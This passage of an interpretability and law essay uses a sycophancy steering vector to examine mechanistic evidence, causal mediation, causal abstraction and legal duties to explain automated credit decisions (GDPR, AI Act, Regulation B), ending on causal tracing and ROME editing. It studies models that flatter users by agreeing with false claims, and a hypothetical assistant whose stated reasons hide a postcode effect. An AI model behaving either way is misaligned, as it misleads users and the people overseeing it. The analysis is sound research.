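The developer's candidate part cannot be the whole activation at layer 13. Within a single pass, all the information about the prompt that reaches later layers goes through the activations at that layer. They therefore lie between the prompt and the reply for any behaviour at all. Her claim has to concern the amount of activation along the steering vector v:

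s = (h · v) / |v|

Adding αv to the activation changes s by α|v|, so she can calculate where steering will put s before she sees a single reply.

| Experiment | What the developer does | What would support the mechanism claim |
|---|---|---|
| Observe (top-down) | Asks about mistaken claims with and without the user's endorsement, and records s | s is higher when the user endorses the claim and the model agrees |
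| Inhibit (bottom-up) | Keeps the user's endorsement but lowers s to its usual level without it | The model agrees less often |
| Stimulate (bottom-up) | Presents the claim as nobody's opinion and raises s to the level seen in flattering replies | The model agrees more often |

A steering experiment provides at most the two bottom-up results. Without the top-down result, the vector could, like the open window, change the outcome without being part of what normally produces it. Some published vectors don't clearly pass even the bottom-up tests. Panickssery and colleagues' vector passed the inhibition test but failed the stimulation test on their multiple-choice questions. Their dessert example suggests the opposite, so the result seems to depend on the kind of question.

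The steered value should also match values that occur without steering. Suppose v has length 1, and s is usually about 2 when the user has no opinion, about 6 when the model flatters the user, and never above 9. Steering with α = 4 raises s from 2 to 6, as in ordinary flattery. Steering with α = 20 raises it to 22. The model may gush, but its reply shows how the later layers handle a value that no ordinary prompt produces. Likewise, steering with α = −20 lowers s from 6 to −14, and the flattery might stop because the model can no longer agree with anything.

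A strength far above natural values therefore fails the matching condition, whatever the result. The developer can try weaker settings. If the effect persists at α = 4, she has a matched experiment and doesn't need the strong one. If it appears only above α = 10, ordinary activations never reach the threshold. She has then found a way to cause flattery, but the model may never produce flattery that way on its own.

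Timing can also produce a mismatch. Kelkar and colleagues add their vectors at every token. If s naturally rises for only a few tokens after the user gives an opinion, a constant push resembles the steady 80 pulses more than the bursts. A natural value of s also doesn't guarantee a natural activation. Grant and colleagues showed that individually ordinary values can form a combination that never occurs.

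### When every test succeeds and the part does nothing

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, argue that the revised test is still inadequate. They consider two meanings of a part lying "between" input and output. If it only means being somewhere on a causal path, observation plus either bottom-up experiment would show this, and the matching condition is unnecessary. If it means that influence actually travels from the input through the part to the output, all four conditions can hold even when this never happens.

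Their counterexample is an abstract set of equations, but it is easy to restate in the developer's terms. Suppose s takes only the values 2 and 6, and the model works differently on three topics.

| Topic | Does the user's opinion change s? | Does s change the reply? | Successful experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | No, s is always 6 | Yes | Inhibit: lowering s to 2 stops the flattery |
| Food | No, s is always 2 | Yes | Stimulate: raising s to 6 causes flattery |
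| Business plans | Yes, it raises s from 2 to 6 | No, another route decides the reply | Observe: s rises as the model flatters |

A developer who happened to run each experiment on a different topic would get three successes with matched values, even though there is no topic on which the user's opinion affects the reply by changing s.

Using the same prompts for all three experiments would help. A more direct check is to ask about a claim without the user's opinion, but set s to the value it had when the user gave one. Everything else at layer 13 stays as it was. If Y is the rate at which the model agrees, then

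indirect effect = Y(no opinion, s from the opinion run) − Y(no opinion, s unchanged)

Suppose the model agrees with mistaken claims 10% of the time without the user's opinion and 50% with it. If transferring s alone raises agreement from 10% to 22%, then 12 of the 40 points can pass through this direction. In the counterexample, transferring s has no effect on any topic. For politics and food, s is the same in both runs, so the transfer changes nothing, and for business plans, s does not affect the reply. Measuring an effect by transferring s in this way is called causal mediation analysis. Baumgartner and Casini recommend a related test, in which the experimenter blocks the other route and checks whether the input still affects the output.

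They also object that the revised test cannot exclude anything. Craver and colleagues offer it only as a sufficient condition, because some genuine components would fail it. Removing one kidney may make no measurable difference if the other compensates. A bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the axle between the pedals, is essential for riding, but nobody can set the bicycle moving by stimulating the bracket. Baumgartner and Casini reply that if stable supports like this count as components, it is hard to see why gravity and road friction don't. The developer has a similar problem with the model's final layer. Removing it would stop the flattery, but it would also stop the model from giving any sensible reply.

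Researchers who study circuits have a partial answer in minimality, one of the criteria that Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe in *Evaluating Explanations*. A circuit is minimal if, for each component, removing it makes a large difference once some set of other components has been removed. Both kidneys meet this criterion, because removing either one matters a great deal when the other is missing. A component that makes no difference in any combination can be left out. This handles backups better than removing one part at a time, but the number of combinations grows so quickly that researchers usually have to search approximately. Minimality also doesn't settle what to do about the final layer, for which the developer would need to compare the effect on flattery with the effect on other replies.

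Baumgartner and Casini prefer a different theory, which turns the original objection into a definition. A set of parts constitutes a phenomenon if every possible cause of the phenomenon also affects at least one of those parts, and if no part in the set is redundant. This definition separates components from everything else, but because it covers every possible cause, researchers can only gain confidence that a set meets it by repeatedly failing to find an exception.

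Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, goes further, arguing that the revised test leaves nothing distinctive about constitutive relevance. The test replaces a hierarchy of wholes and parts with a sequence of causes in time. Şerban uses experiments on the action potential, the electrical signal of a nerve cell, to argue that the experiments that pass the test establish causal mediation, and that scientists can interpret them without a further relation of constitution. On this view, mechanistic research explains so much because it has good methods for studying causes at several scales.

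Whether or not Şerban is right about biology, the conclusion lets the developer test whether s carries the influence of the user's opinion without deciding what it is for a part to constitute a whole. But it also makes the mechanistic standard look less like a separate kind of evidence and more like a demand for many more steps between prompt and reply, because one intermediate quantity explains little about how the model works.

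### How much of the chain an explanation needs

Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation in mechanistic interpretability to be model-level, ontic, falsifiable and causal-mechanistic, which means tracing the whole causal chain. The sycophancy vector meets some of these criteria better than others.

A model-level explanation concerns the network itself, not the software around it. The vector qualifies, but an account of layer 13 would not explain flattery caused by a chat product's standing instruction or by the way the product selects among several draft replies.

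An ontic explanation refers to things that exist in the model, not to convenient fictions. The developer needs to show that the model uses the direction v. Showing that v exists is not enough, since any list of numbers of the right length, other than all zeros, defines a direction. Whether her explanation is falsifiable depends on how she words it. An experiment could show that "subtracting v will reduce agreement with mistaken claims about medicine" is false, but almost any result would be compatible with "the vector captures something like sycophancy".

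The vector fails the causal-mechanistic requirement, which is a chain from cause to effect with no unexplained gaps. Even if the mediation test succeeds, large gaps remain in how the user's opinion raises s and how s changes the reply. To fill the first, the developer would have to find the attention heads and feed-forward blocks that add to this direction when a user states an opinion. To fill the second, she would have to find the later components that respond to it and work out what they do. Successful steering doesn't fill either gap, because it is compatible with many different mechanisms.

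Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that how precise an explanation should be depends on what people want from it, and that a rougher one may be enough for monitoring or steering a model. A guarantee about a safety-critical system would need a more precise explanation.

Meeting all four requirements may not settle which explanation to believe. *Evaluating Explanations* opens with two research teams that studied the same algorithmic task and proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model. To help choose between such rivals, Ayonrinde and Jaburi list "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. These include accuracy, which is how well an explanation fits the data its makers already had, and fruitfulness, which is how well it fits data they had not seen. Simplicity also counts in its favour, as does unification, which is the ability to connect observations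 that seem unrelated.

One of the more useful virtues is being hard to vary. They score an explanation E as

hv(E) = log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

and call it hard to vary if no small edit would raise the score. Suppose the developer says that her vector reduces agreement with opinions, and then discovers, as Buchan did, that it also reduces agreement with plain facts. She could add "and with facts, though less". If the addition improves the fit by 8 bits and takes 5 bits to state, the score rises by 3, so the original explanation was easy to improve. If she then adds separate exceptions for cats, taxes and the shape of the Earth, each one may cost more than it gains. At that point, she would do better to look for a different explanation.

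By this standard, sparse autoencoders and circuit explanations have different weaknesses. A sparse autoencoder may list features that are active but barely affect the output, so researchers can add more features with little risk of being wrong. Circuit explanations do well on causal detail but poorly on unification, because researchers tend to study one task at a time and seldom check whether the same parts serve other tasks.

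Ayonrinde and Jaburi are most hopeful about compact proofs, in which researchers turn an explanation of a model into a program that proves a minimum level of accuracy for it. Checking every possible input would always give a guarantee, but this takes an enormous amount of computation and requires no understanding. A good explanation allows a shorter proof with a guarantee nearly as strong. When Ayonrinde and Jaburi wrote in 2025, nobody knew how to get informative guarantees this way for much larger models.

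### Causal abstraction

In one sense, developers already have a complete causal account of every language model, because they know all the weights and can calculate each activation from the ones before it. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) starts from this point. People still lack a simpler algorithm that they can follow and that is true to those details. Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when a simple algorithm meets that description.

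Researchers first write down the algorithm they think the network follows. They assign a group of the network's activations to each variable in the algorithm, and say how to translate the values of the activations into values of the variable. Then they check that the two behave alike under intervention. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the condition as

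τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, and i is a change to the network. The function τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's, and ω translates the change into a change to the algorithm. The equation requires that changing the network, running it and translating the resulting values gives the same result as translating the change, applying it to the algorithm and running the algorithm.

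Their example is a small network with four inputs, each 0 or 1. The proposed algorithm checks whether the first two inputs are equal, checks whether the last two are equal, and answers "yes" if both checks give the same result. Two units in the network's first hidden layer stand for the first check:

H₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)  H₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

If x₁ and x₂ are equal, both units are 0. If they differ, one unit is 1 and the other is 0. So "H₁ equals H₂" means "the first pair matches".

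To test this, a researcher runs the network on (1, 1, 0, 0), where both pairs match and the answer should be "yes". She then copies in the values of H₁ and H₂ from a run on (1, 0, 0, 0), where the first pair doesn't match. Under the algorithm, the answer should change to "no", even though the network's actual inputs still match. This is activation patching with a definite prediction. Since the copied values come from a real run, each group of units stays within its natural range, much as the matching condition requires.

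A comparable account of flattery might say that the model rates how plausible a claim is from 0 to 10, adds 4 if the user believes it, and agrees if the total is above 5. The model would then agree with a claim rated 3 only if the user believed it, and would disagree with a claim rated 0 either way. The developer would have to find activations that correspond to the rating and to the user's belief. She could then copy the activations for a rating of 0 into a run where the user believes a claim rated 3, and check that the model stops agreeing. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues measure how closely an algorithm fits by the share of such predictions that are correct, so an imperfect account can still receive partial credit.

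Steering is a much less thorough test than this. Adding v could equally correspond to raising the bonus of 4, raising the rating or lowering the threshold of 5. All three changes make the model agree more often, and only experiments on the other variables can distinguish them. The mediation test from earlier also fits the framework, as an algorithm with three variables in a chain: the user's opinion, s and the reply.

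The translation is a weak point in the theory because researchers who may use any translation, however contrived, can make a network appear to follow algorithms that have little to do with it. Geiger, Harding and Icard warn that looser rules on translation allow too many claims about what a system represents. The equation does not determine how strict the rules should be, so that is still a matter of judgement.

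### Is there one true decomposition?

Williams and colleagues think that researchers should question the assumption of the One True Decomposition, their name for the idea that a model has one correct set of parts. People who search for a model's mechanism often assume this. Williams and colleagues point to feature splitting, in which changing a sparse autoencoder's settings produces more or fewer features, some finer-grained than others. If the model has one true set of features, at least some of these results must be wrong. But biologists treat a nerve cell as both a single part of a brain circuit and a collection of ion channels. Each level can have its own mechanism, and which one a scientist studies depends on what she wants to know.

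Williams and colleagues therefore favour pluralism, in which researchers judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. A coarse set of parts might be best for controlling flattery and a finer one for detecting deception. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the best explanation depends partly on people's purposes and concepts, but they also hold that a trained network contains a unique underlying explanation of its behaviour, which researchers should try to match.

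Two decompositions of the small network's algorithm can both be right. The version above checks each pair and then compares the results. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe another that checks the first pair, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and then copies that answer to the output. Anyone who knows the intermediate values in one version can calculate those in the other.

The two versions are consistent about the first check's effect once researchers specify exactly which values they change and which they hold fixed. In the original, changing only the first check's result changes the answer. In the alternative, the answer comes from somewhere else and is held fixed, so changing the first check's result doesn't affect it. That change is equivalent to changing both checks at once in the original, which also leaves the answer the same.

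This gives the developer some freedom in how she divides up the model. She could describe flattery in terms of directions, attention heads or larger stages of processing, and more than one description might be correct. She would still have to show that the parts she names carry the influence of the user's opinion to the reply. If two descriptions predict different replies after the same change to the same activations, at least one is wrong, and she can run the model to find out which.

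## The legal standard: explanations owed to people and regulators

A legal duty to explain depends on who receives the explanation, even though the mechanism being explained stays the same. The law requires one party to tell another something specific, usually so that the recipient can act on it, for example by contesting a refusal.

The table sets out five duties that could arise when a lender uses AI to assess a loan application. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data, and its AI Act regulates AI systems according to how risky their use is. Under the AI Act, the company that develops a system is the provider and the organisation that uses it is the deployer.

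| Duty | Who explains | To whom | What | What for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation that controls the data processing | The person the data is about, on request | The logic of an automated decision and its consequences | Giving her view and contesting the decision |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender | The consumer, on request | How automated processing affected the assessment of her creditworthiness | Giving her view and asking for a review |
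| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider | The deployer | What the system can and can't do, and how to interpret its output | Using the system properly |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | The person the decision affects, on request | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Exercising her rights, such as contesting the decision |
| US Regulation B | The lender | The applicant | The main reasons for a refusal | Correcting mistakes and spotting discrimination |

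### The GDPR and a refused phone contract

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises, or the person has explicitly agreed to. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, it must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

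That list doesn't include an explanation. The right to one appears in recital 71, and recitals help courts interpret a law but aren't binding on their own. Article 15(1)(h) is binding, but it refers only to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation or a weaker right to be informed.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled much of that dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had judged her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it didn't have to tell her anything more.

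An Austrian court ruled against the agency in 2019. The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the court found that she couldn't work out from this how it had arrived at her score. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, then decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had told her nothing new. CK sued again. By then there was also reason to doubt what the agency had told her, because the information it sent her showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal was that she couldn't pay €10 a month.

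The second Austrian court appointed an expert, who wanted the agency to disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this information, the agency would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Austrian court referred the case to the CJEU, which held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to reach the result. The judges chose this wording partly by comparing translations of the GDPR, since the Czech and Polish versions use words that mean "procedure" and "principles" where the English has "logic". They also relied on the purpose of the right, which is to help people understand the reasons for a decision so that they can contest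 it effectively.

The judges held that an organisation can't meet its duty by handing over an algorithm or another complex formula, or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. This is almost the opposite of the mechanistic standard, under which a gap in the causal chain counts against an explanation. But an organisation can't refuse to explain on the grounds that its system is too complicated, and it still has to make clear which of the person's data it used.

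The judges suggested that the Austrian court might accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed with different personal data. This explanation answers a counterfactual question about CK's data, not about the model's activations. The agency could answer it by rerunning the assessment with a different income or address. The judges' suggestion concerned this kind of profiling, so such an explanation may not be enough in every case.

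The words "actually applied" mean that a clear account of a calculation that didn't determine the outcome wouldn't be enough. If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the one the agency had described to CK, the agency had to explain the difference and how it reached the actual result.

This also makes it hard to defend explanations that describe only how a system works in general. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, reports that an Amsterdam appeal court had required a company to disclose only the overall weights of the factors it used. Those weights can mislead. A model that gives income half the weight across all applications might still refuse one applicant because of her credit history.

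The CJEU held that an organisation claiming a trade secret must give the information it wants to protect to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The court found this incompatible with the GDPR, which requires a case-by-case decision. A lender might therefore be able to keep a steering vector's numbers secret, but it would still have to give the applicant some reasons.

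A lender also can't necessarily avoid these duties by having an employee sign the refusal. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. It matters whether the employee reads the application and reaches her own view or approves whatever the system recommends.

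### What the AI Act adds, and when

Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness. Under Article 13, the provider must make such a system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, abilities and limitations. The article gives no direct rights to the people being assessed, such as loan applicants.

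Suppose our developer sells her steered model to a lender. In Buchan's tests, steering against agreement also reduced agreement with correct statements. If the developer's vector does the same, the assistant may wrongly doubt accurate statements in loan applications, and she should warn the lender of this in the instructions. The warning is a claim about the vector's effects, so she needs good tests to support it but no account of the mechanism.

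Article 86 gives the affected person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. It covers decisions based on the system's output, so it can apply even when a human makes the final decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed some of the AI Act's dates shortly before most of it was due to apply. For Annex III systems, it delayed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. This delayed Article 13, which is in Section 2. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as Agent Liability EU's guide for deployers, *EU AI Act Article 86*, points out. The Omnibus did not delay that chapter and kept 2 August 2026 as the general date, so Article 86 has applied since then, at least formally.

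Article 86's practical effect before December 2027 is less certain. The Omnibus did postpone the rule in Article 6 that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk until that rule applies, so Article 86 does not yet cover anything. An applicant could reply that Annex III already identifies the systems, and that the legislators would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to. I find the applicant's argument more convincing, but a court could reasonably disagree.

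Lenders have another argument that Article 86 doesn't cover systems they already use. The European Parliament and Council also amended Article 111 so that the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before Chapter III's start date only if the design later changes significantly. For a credit system, that date is presumably 2 December 2027. The wording isn't limited to Chapter III, so it may exempt older systems from Article 86 as well. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

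Consumer loans may fall outside Article 86, which applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski argues that the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive does provide it, so a refused borrower should rely on that directive instead. As adopted, the directive required member states to apply its rules from 20 November 2026. Under those rules, a lender owes an explanation whenever its assessment involves automated processing of personal data, a much lower threshold than "solely automated". Article 86 might still cover anything the directive leaves out, because the exclusion applies only "to the extent" that other law provides the right.

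### US refusal notices and NIST's principles

In the United States, the duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. A lender generally has 30 days to notify an applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It isn't enough to say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or meet the lender's internal standards.

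The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, which is close to the CJEU's "actually applied". The American duty is lighter in other respects. The commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and a lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying what length it wanted.

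The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 that applied these rules to AI. It held that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender can't give specific and accurate reasons, and may not tick the nearest reason on a sample form if it isn't the real one. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check the current status of both circulars before citing them. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, so it doesn't depend on the circulars.

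The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has no power to impose such duties, but in 2021 it published four principles of explainable AI:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended audience can understand them.
- Explanation accuracy: they correctly reflect how the system produced the output.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output.

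The principles are useful here because they separate being understandable from being accurate. A borrower would learn little from a full and accurate list of activations, and might easily understand a friendly letter that is wrong. The knowledge limits principle also applies well to steering, because a steering vector tested on multiple-choice questions may not work as intended on loan applications.

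### A loan refused with a steered assistant's help

Suppose a woman applies for an €8,000 loan with repayments of €250 a month. Her bank statements show a freelance income of €2,000 a month, and she already pays €900 a month on other debts. She writes that her monthly income is about to rise to €4,000 but sends no evidence. The lender caps debt payments, including those on the new loan, at 40% of income.

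An assistant based on a language model reads the application, works out the figures and makes a recommendation. An earlier version tended to treat whatever applicants said about their prospects as true. It would have used the expected income, found that payments came to €1,150 out of €4,000, or about 29%, and recommended approval. The lender now uses a version from which our developer has subtracted her sycophancy vector. This version uses the documented income, finds that payments come to €1,150 out of €2,000, or 57.5%, and recommends refusal. A loan officer looks at the recommendation and refuses the loan.

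If the applicant asks why, the lender can give her the following facts.

| What she needs to know | The lender's answer |
|---|---|
| Which of her data counted | Documented income of €2,000 and debt payments of €900. Her expected income didn't count because she sent no evidence for it. |
| How the data led to the refusal | Payments would take 57.5% of her income, and the limit is 40%. |
| What would have changed the result | A documented income of at least €2,875, or existing payments of no more than €550 |
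| What the AI system did | It read her documents, calculated the percentage and recommended refusal. An officer then made the decision. |

With these facts, she can point out that one of the debts was paid off last month, send a signed contract, or ask for a smaller loan. In the United States, the lender could give much shorter reasons, for example that her obligations are too high for her income and that it couldn't verify the income she expected.

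Suppose instead that the lender sends the applicant a true account of how the developer built the vector and subtracted it at layer 13 to make the model agree less with users. The lender could add that the original model would have recommended approval. By the interventionist standard, the subtraction is a cause of the modified model's recommendation.

This account contains none of the four answers. The lender used the same vector for everyone who applied that day, including applicants it approved, so the vector can't show what was different about her application. The account also omits her income, her debts and the 40% limit. She can't learn from "agrees less with users" that the lender ignored her expected income because she sent no evidence of it, and she can't change a direction in activation space.

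The account could still matter to a regulator, who would want to know what had changed and when if the new version refused far more women than men. The applicant might want to know that too if she suspected discrimination. But to show discrimination, either of them would need to compare decisions across applicants, and the vector's numbers wouldn't provide that comparison.

### Meeting the law without looking inside

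If accurate, the answers in the table would probably satisfy the GDPR as the CJEU interprets it. They contain nothing about activations, weights or attention heads. The lender could give the same answers if the assistant were a different model, or if an employee had done the calculation by hand.

Accuracy is the difficult part. If ordinary software calculates the percentage and applies the limit, the lender can easily check that the rule decided the case. If the language model decides without a fixed rule and then writes the reasons itself, the lender needs to test those reasons, which it can do without examining the model's internals. It could resubmit the application with a documented income of €3,000, which brings payments down to about 38%. If the assistant still recommends refusal, but recommends approval when the lender deletes the applicant's postcode, then the letter about her income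 is misleading.

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) scores ten explanation methods on how well they suit the AI Act. All ten are model-agnostic, meaning they study the relation between a model's inputs and outputs. They can therefore be used on any model, but they reveal nothing about its internals.

For Article 86, they decided that an explanation should have three qualities. It should be faithful, meaning that it names the factors that influenced the result and leaves out those that didn't. It should be robust, so that small, irrelevant changes to the case don't produce a different explanation. It should also be sparse, because a person can't do much with a list of 200 factors. They gave each method marks out of five for these properties, gave resistance to deliberate manipulation half weight within robustness,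 and averaged the three results. Working through their marks gives these scores for four of the methods:

| Method | How it explains a result | Faithful | Robust | Sparse | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Gives each input a share of the credit or blame | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | Finds a short if-then rule that holds the result in place | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | Searches for small changes to the input that would reverse the result | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
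| LIME | Fits a simpler model to cases close to this one | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

DiCE gives the kind of answer the CJEU suggested, but it scores poorly on robustness because separate runs can produce different changes. For our applicant, one run might return "earn more" and another "pay off a debt." Both could be correct, so this may be less of a fault than the score implies, although two people with the same finances could receive different advice.

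I wouldn't rely much on the exact numbers. The marks come from a reading of the literature, not from tests on real decisions. ChatGPT proposed the initial marks, and the researchers changed all of them. They then varied the legal weights by up to 0.2 and found that the rankings held, but this doesn't test the marks, which seem more doubtful than the weights. Sovrano and colleagues say that a high score isn't proof of compliance. Still, the study supports the general point that researchers can assess explanations under Article 86 without asking for information about a model's internals.

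### Does the law want an explanation or a justification?

Górski thinks even a good technical explanation is the wrong thing to give a consumer. Most explanation tools are meant for developers who want to find faults, and lawyers who try them find that the output bears little resemblance to the arguments they normally work with. The tools also approximate the model, so their output may not match how the model reached its result. Handing over the source code, weights or training data wouldn't help either, because somebody would still have to connect them to the consumer's situation.

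Górski's alternative starts from a distinction in the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, how somebody arrives at a conclusion, and the context of justification, how they defend it. A judge may reach a view through intuition, mood or prejudice, but we expect a written judgment that sets out the facts, the relevant law and an argument connecting them. We don't ask for a record of the neurons that fired while she was thinking. If she relies on an expert witness, she can't simply say that the expert decided. He thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet the same expectation, and that the right to an explanation should include a legal justification as well as technical information.

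On this view, the letter to the applicant should also say why the lender may consider her debts, why it has a 40% limit, and why it asks for evidence of future income. This seems right to me, because she might accept the calculation and still argue that the rule is unfair to freelancers. A report on which inputs mattered most wouldn't help her make that argument.

The best reply comes from the judgment in CK's case. The CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, so a good argument for the outcome isn't enough if something else produced it. In the postcode example, the lender could still write an excellent justification, because the applicant does exceed the 40% limit. The letter would be lawful in every detail, but it would omit that the assistant had reacted to where she lives, which a faithful explanation would have revealed.

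The comparison with judges also offers limited reassurance, because a judge who writes a judgment has to work through the argument and take responsibility for it, and sometimes changes her mind on the way. If the loan officer checks the documents and applies the 40% rule herself, her justification is also a fair account of how she decided. If she only approves the assistant's recommendation and asks it to draft reasons, nobody has applied the rule, and the lender needs to test the reasons against what the system does. So the lender needs good reasons and evidence that they were the real ones. It needs less evidence about the model when the officer makes more of the decision herself.

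### Where the law asks nothing about the intervention

Most conversations with a chat assistant fall outside these duties. When our developer's model tells a user that her business plan is weak, nobody has refused her anything or made a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. She can ask for a copy of her personal data under other parts of the GDPR, but Article 15(1)(h), Article 86 and Regulation B give her no right to learn why the model criticised the plan or that the developer subtracted a vector.

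The law does cover the intervention itself to some extent when the system is high-risk. *Osborne Clarke's Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI (2026)*, a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, lists the technical documents that a provider must keep for regulators, including a description of relevant changes that the provider makes to the system during its life. A steering vector that alters loan recommendations would presumably count as such a change. The description could state what the developer changed, why, and how she tested it, without explaining how the change works. For Annex III systems, this duty also starts on 2 December 2027.

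Outside assessors may ask for access to a trained model and its parameters only after all other reasonable ways of checking it have failed. Among Annex III uses, outside assessment currently applies only to biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, so the provider of a credit assistant assesses its own compliance. The Act also requires makers of general-purpose models to document them, including how they designed and trained them, but not to show that an alignment intervention is interpretable.

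A vector could also end a lender's exemption from the new rules, if the system is exempt because it was on the market before they applied and the vector significantly changes its design. The test is how much the intervention changes the system, so it would make no difference whether the developer understands her vector completely or found it by trial and error.

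## Experiments on weight edits: does a successful edit show where something is stored?

An apparently easy way to test a location claim, such as "layer 13 is where the model computes its sycophancy", is to edit that part of the model and see whether the behaviour changes. Most research on whether this test works concerns facts, because a fact has a known answer that a researcher can try to replace. The standard methods for finding and changing a fact come from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022).

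### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching. Suppose a researcher wants to know where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls that the Space Needle is in Seattle. She runs it three times:

1. In the clean run, she gives it "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saves every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, she adds random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", and "Seattle" becomes less probable.
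3. In the restoration run, she keeps the noise but puts back one saved activation, at one token and one layer.

She repeats the third run for every token and layer, each time measuring how much the restored activation raises the probability of "Seattle" above its level in the corrupted run. This increase is an indirect effect, like the one measured in the mediation test for sycophancy.

Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 facts. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring the layer 15 activation at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of them. At that token, restoring feed-forward blocks recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They proposed that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject once the model has processed its name, and that attention in later layers carries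 those facts to the end of the prompt.

### Rank-one model editing

To test this, Meng and colleagues developed rank-one model editing (ROME), which treats a feed-forward matrix W as a store of keys and values. The key k is the list of numbers that enters the matrix, and the value Wk is the list that comes out. At the last token of "Space Needle", the key identifies the subject and the value contains the information retrieved about it. To make the model output that the Space Needle is in Paris, the researcher needs a new matrix that returns a different value for that key and changes the values for other keys as little as possible.

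She gets the key, k\*, by averaging the matrix's input over 50 short random texts that end in the subject's name. For the new value, v\*, an optimiser searches for an output that makes the model answer "Paris" but hardly changes how it completes "Space Needle is a". The new matrix is then

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here C summarises how keys vary in ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*), which is v\*, as intended. For any other key k, the output changes by

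(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

If the fraction is zero, the edit does not affect that key. If it is 0.3, the key receives 30% of the change meant for the Space Needle, so researchers need to check similar subjects for unintended changes.

Early edits to GPT-2 XL made the new answer more probable than the old one for 100% of edited prompts and 96.4% of rephrased ones. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the correct answer was more probable than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits generalised best when made in the middle layers at the subject's last token, roughly where tracing had found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

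A successful edit at one layer is weaker evidence than it seems that the fact was stored there. Finding v\* doesn't require knowing where the model stored "Seattle", because the optimiser only searches for an output that makes the later layers produce "Paris". The search isn't restricted to values the model would produce naturally, so the edit may also fail the matching condition. Meng and colleagues themselves conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well. If so, writing a new fact into one of those layers doesn't show that the old fact was there.

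### Does tracing predict the best layer to edit?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested how well tracing results predict the success of edits. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly, then traced each fact and edited it with ROME at nine different layers.

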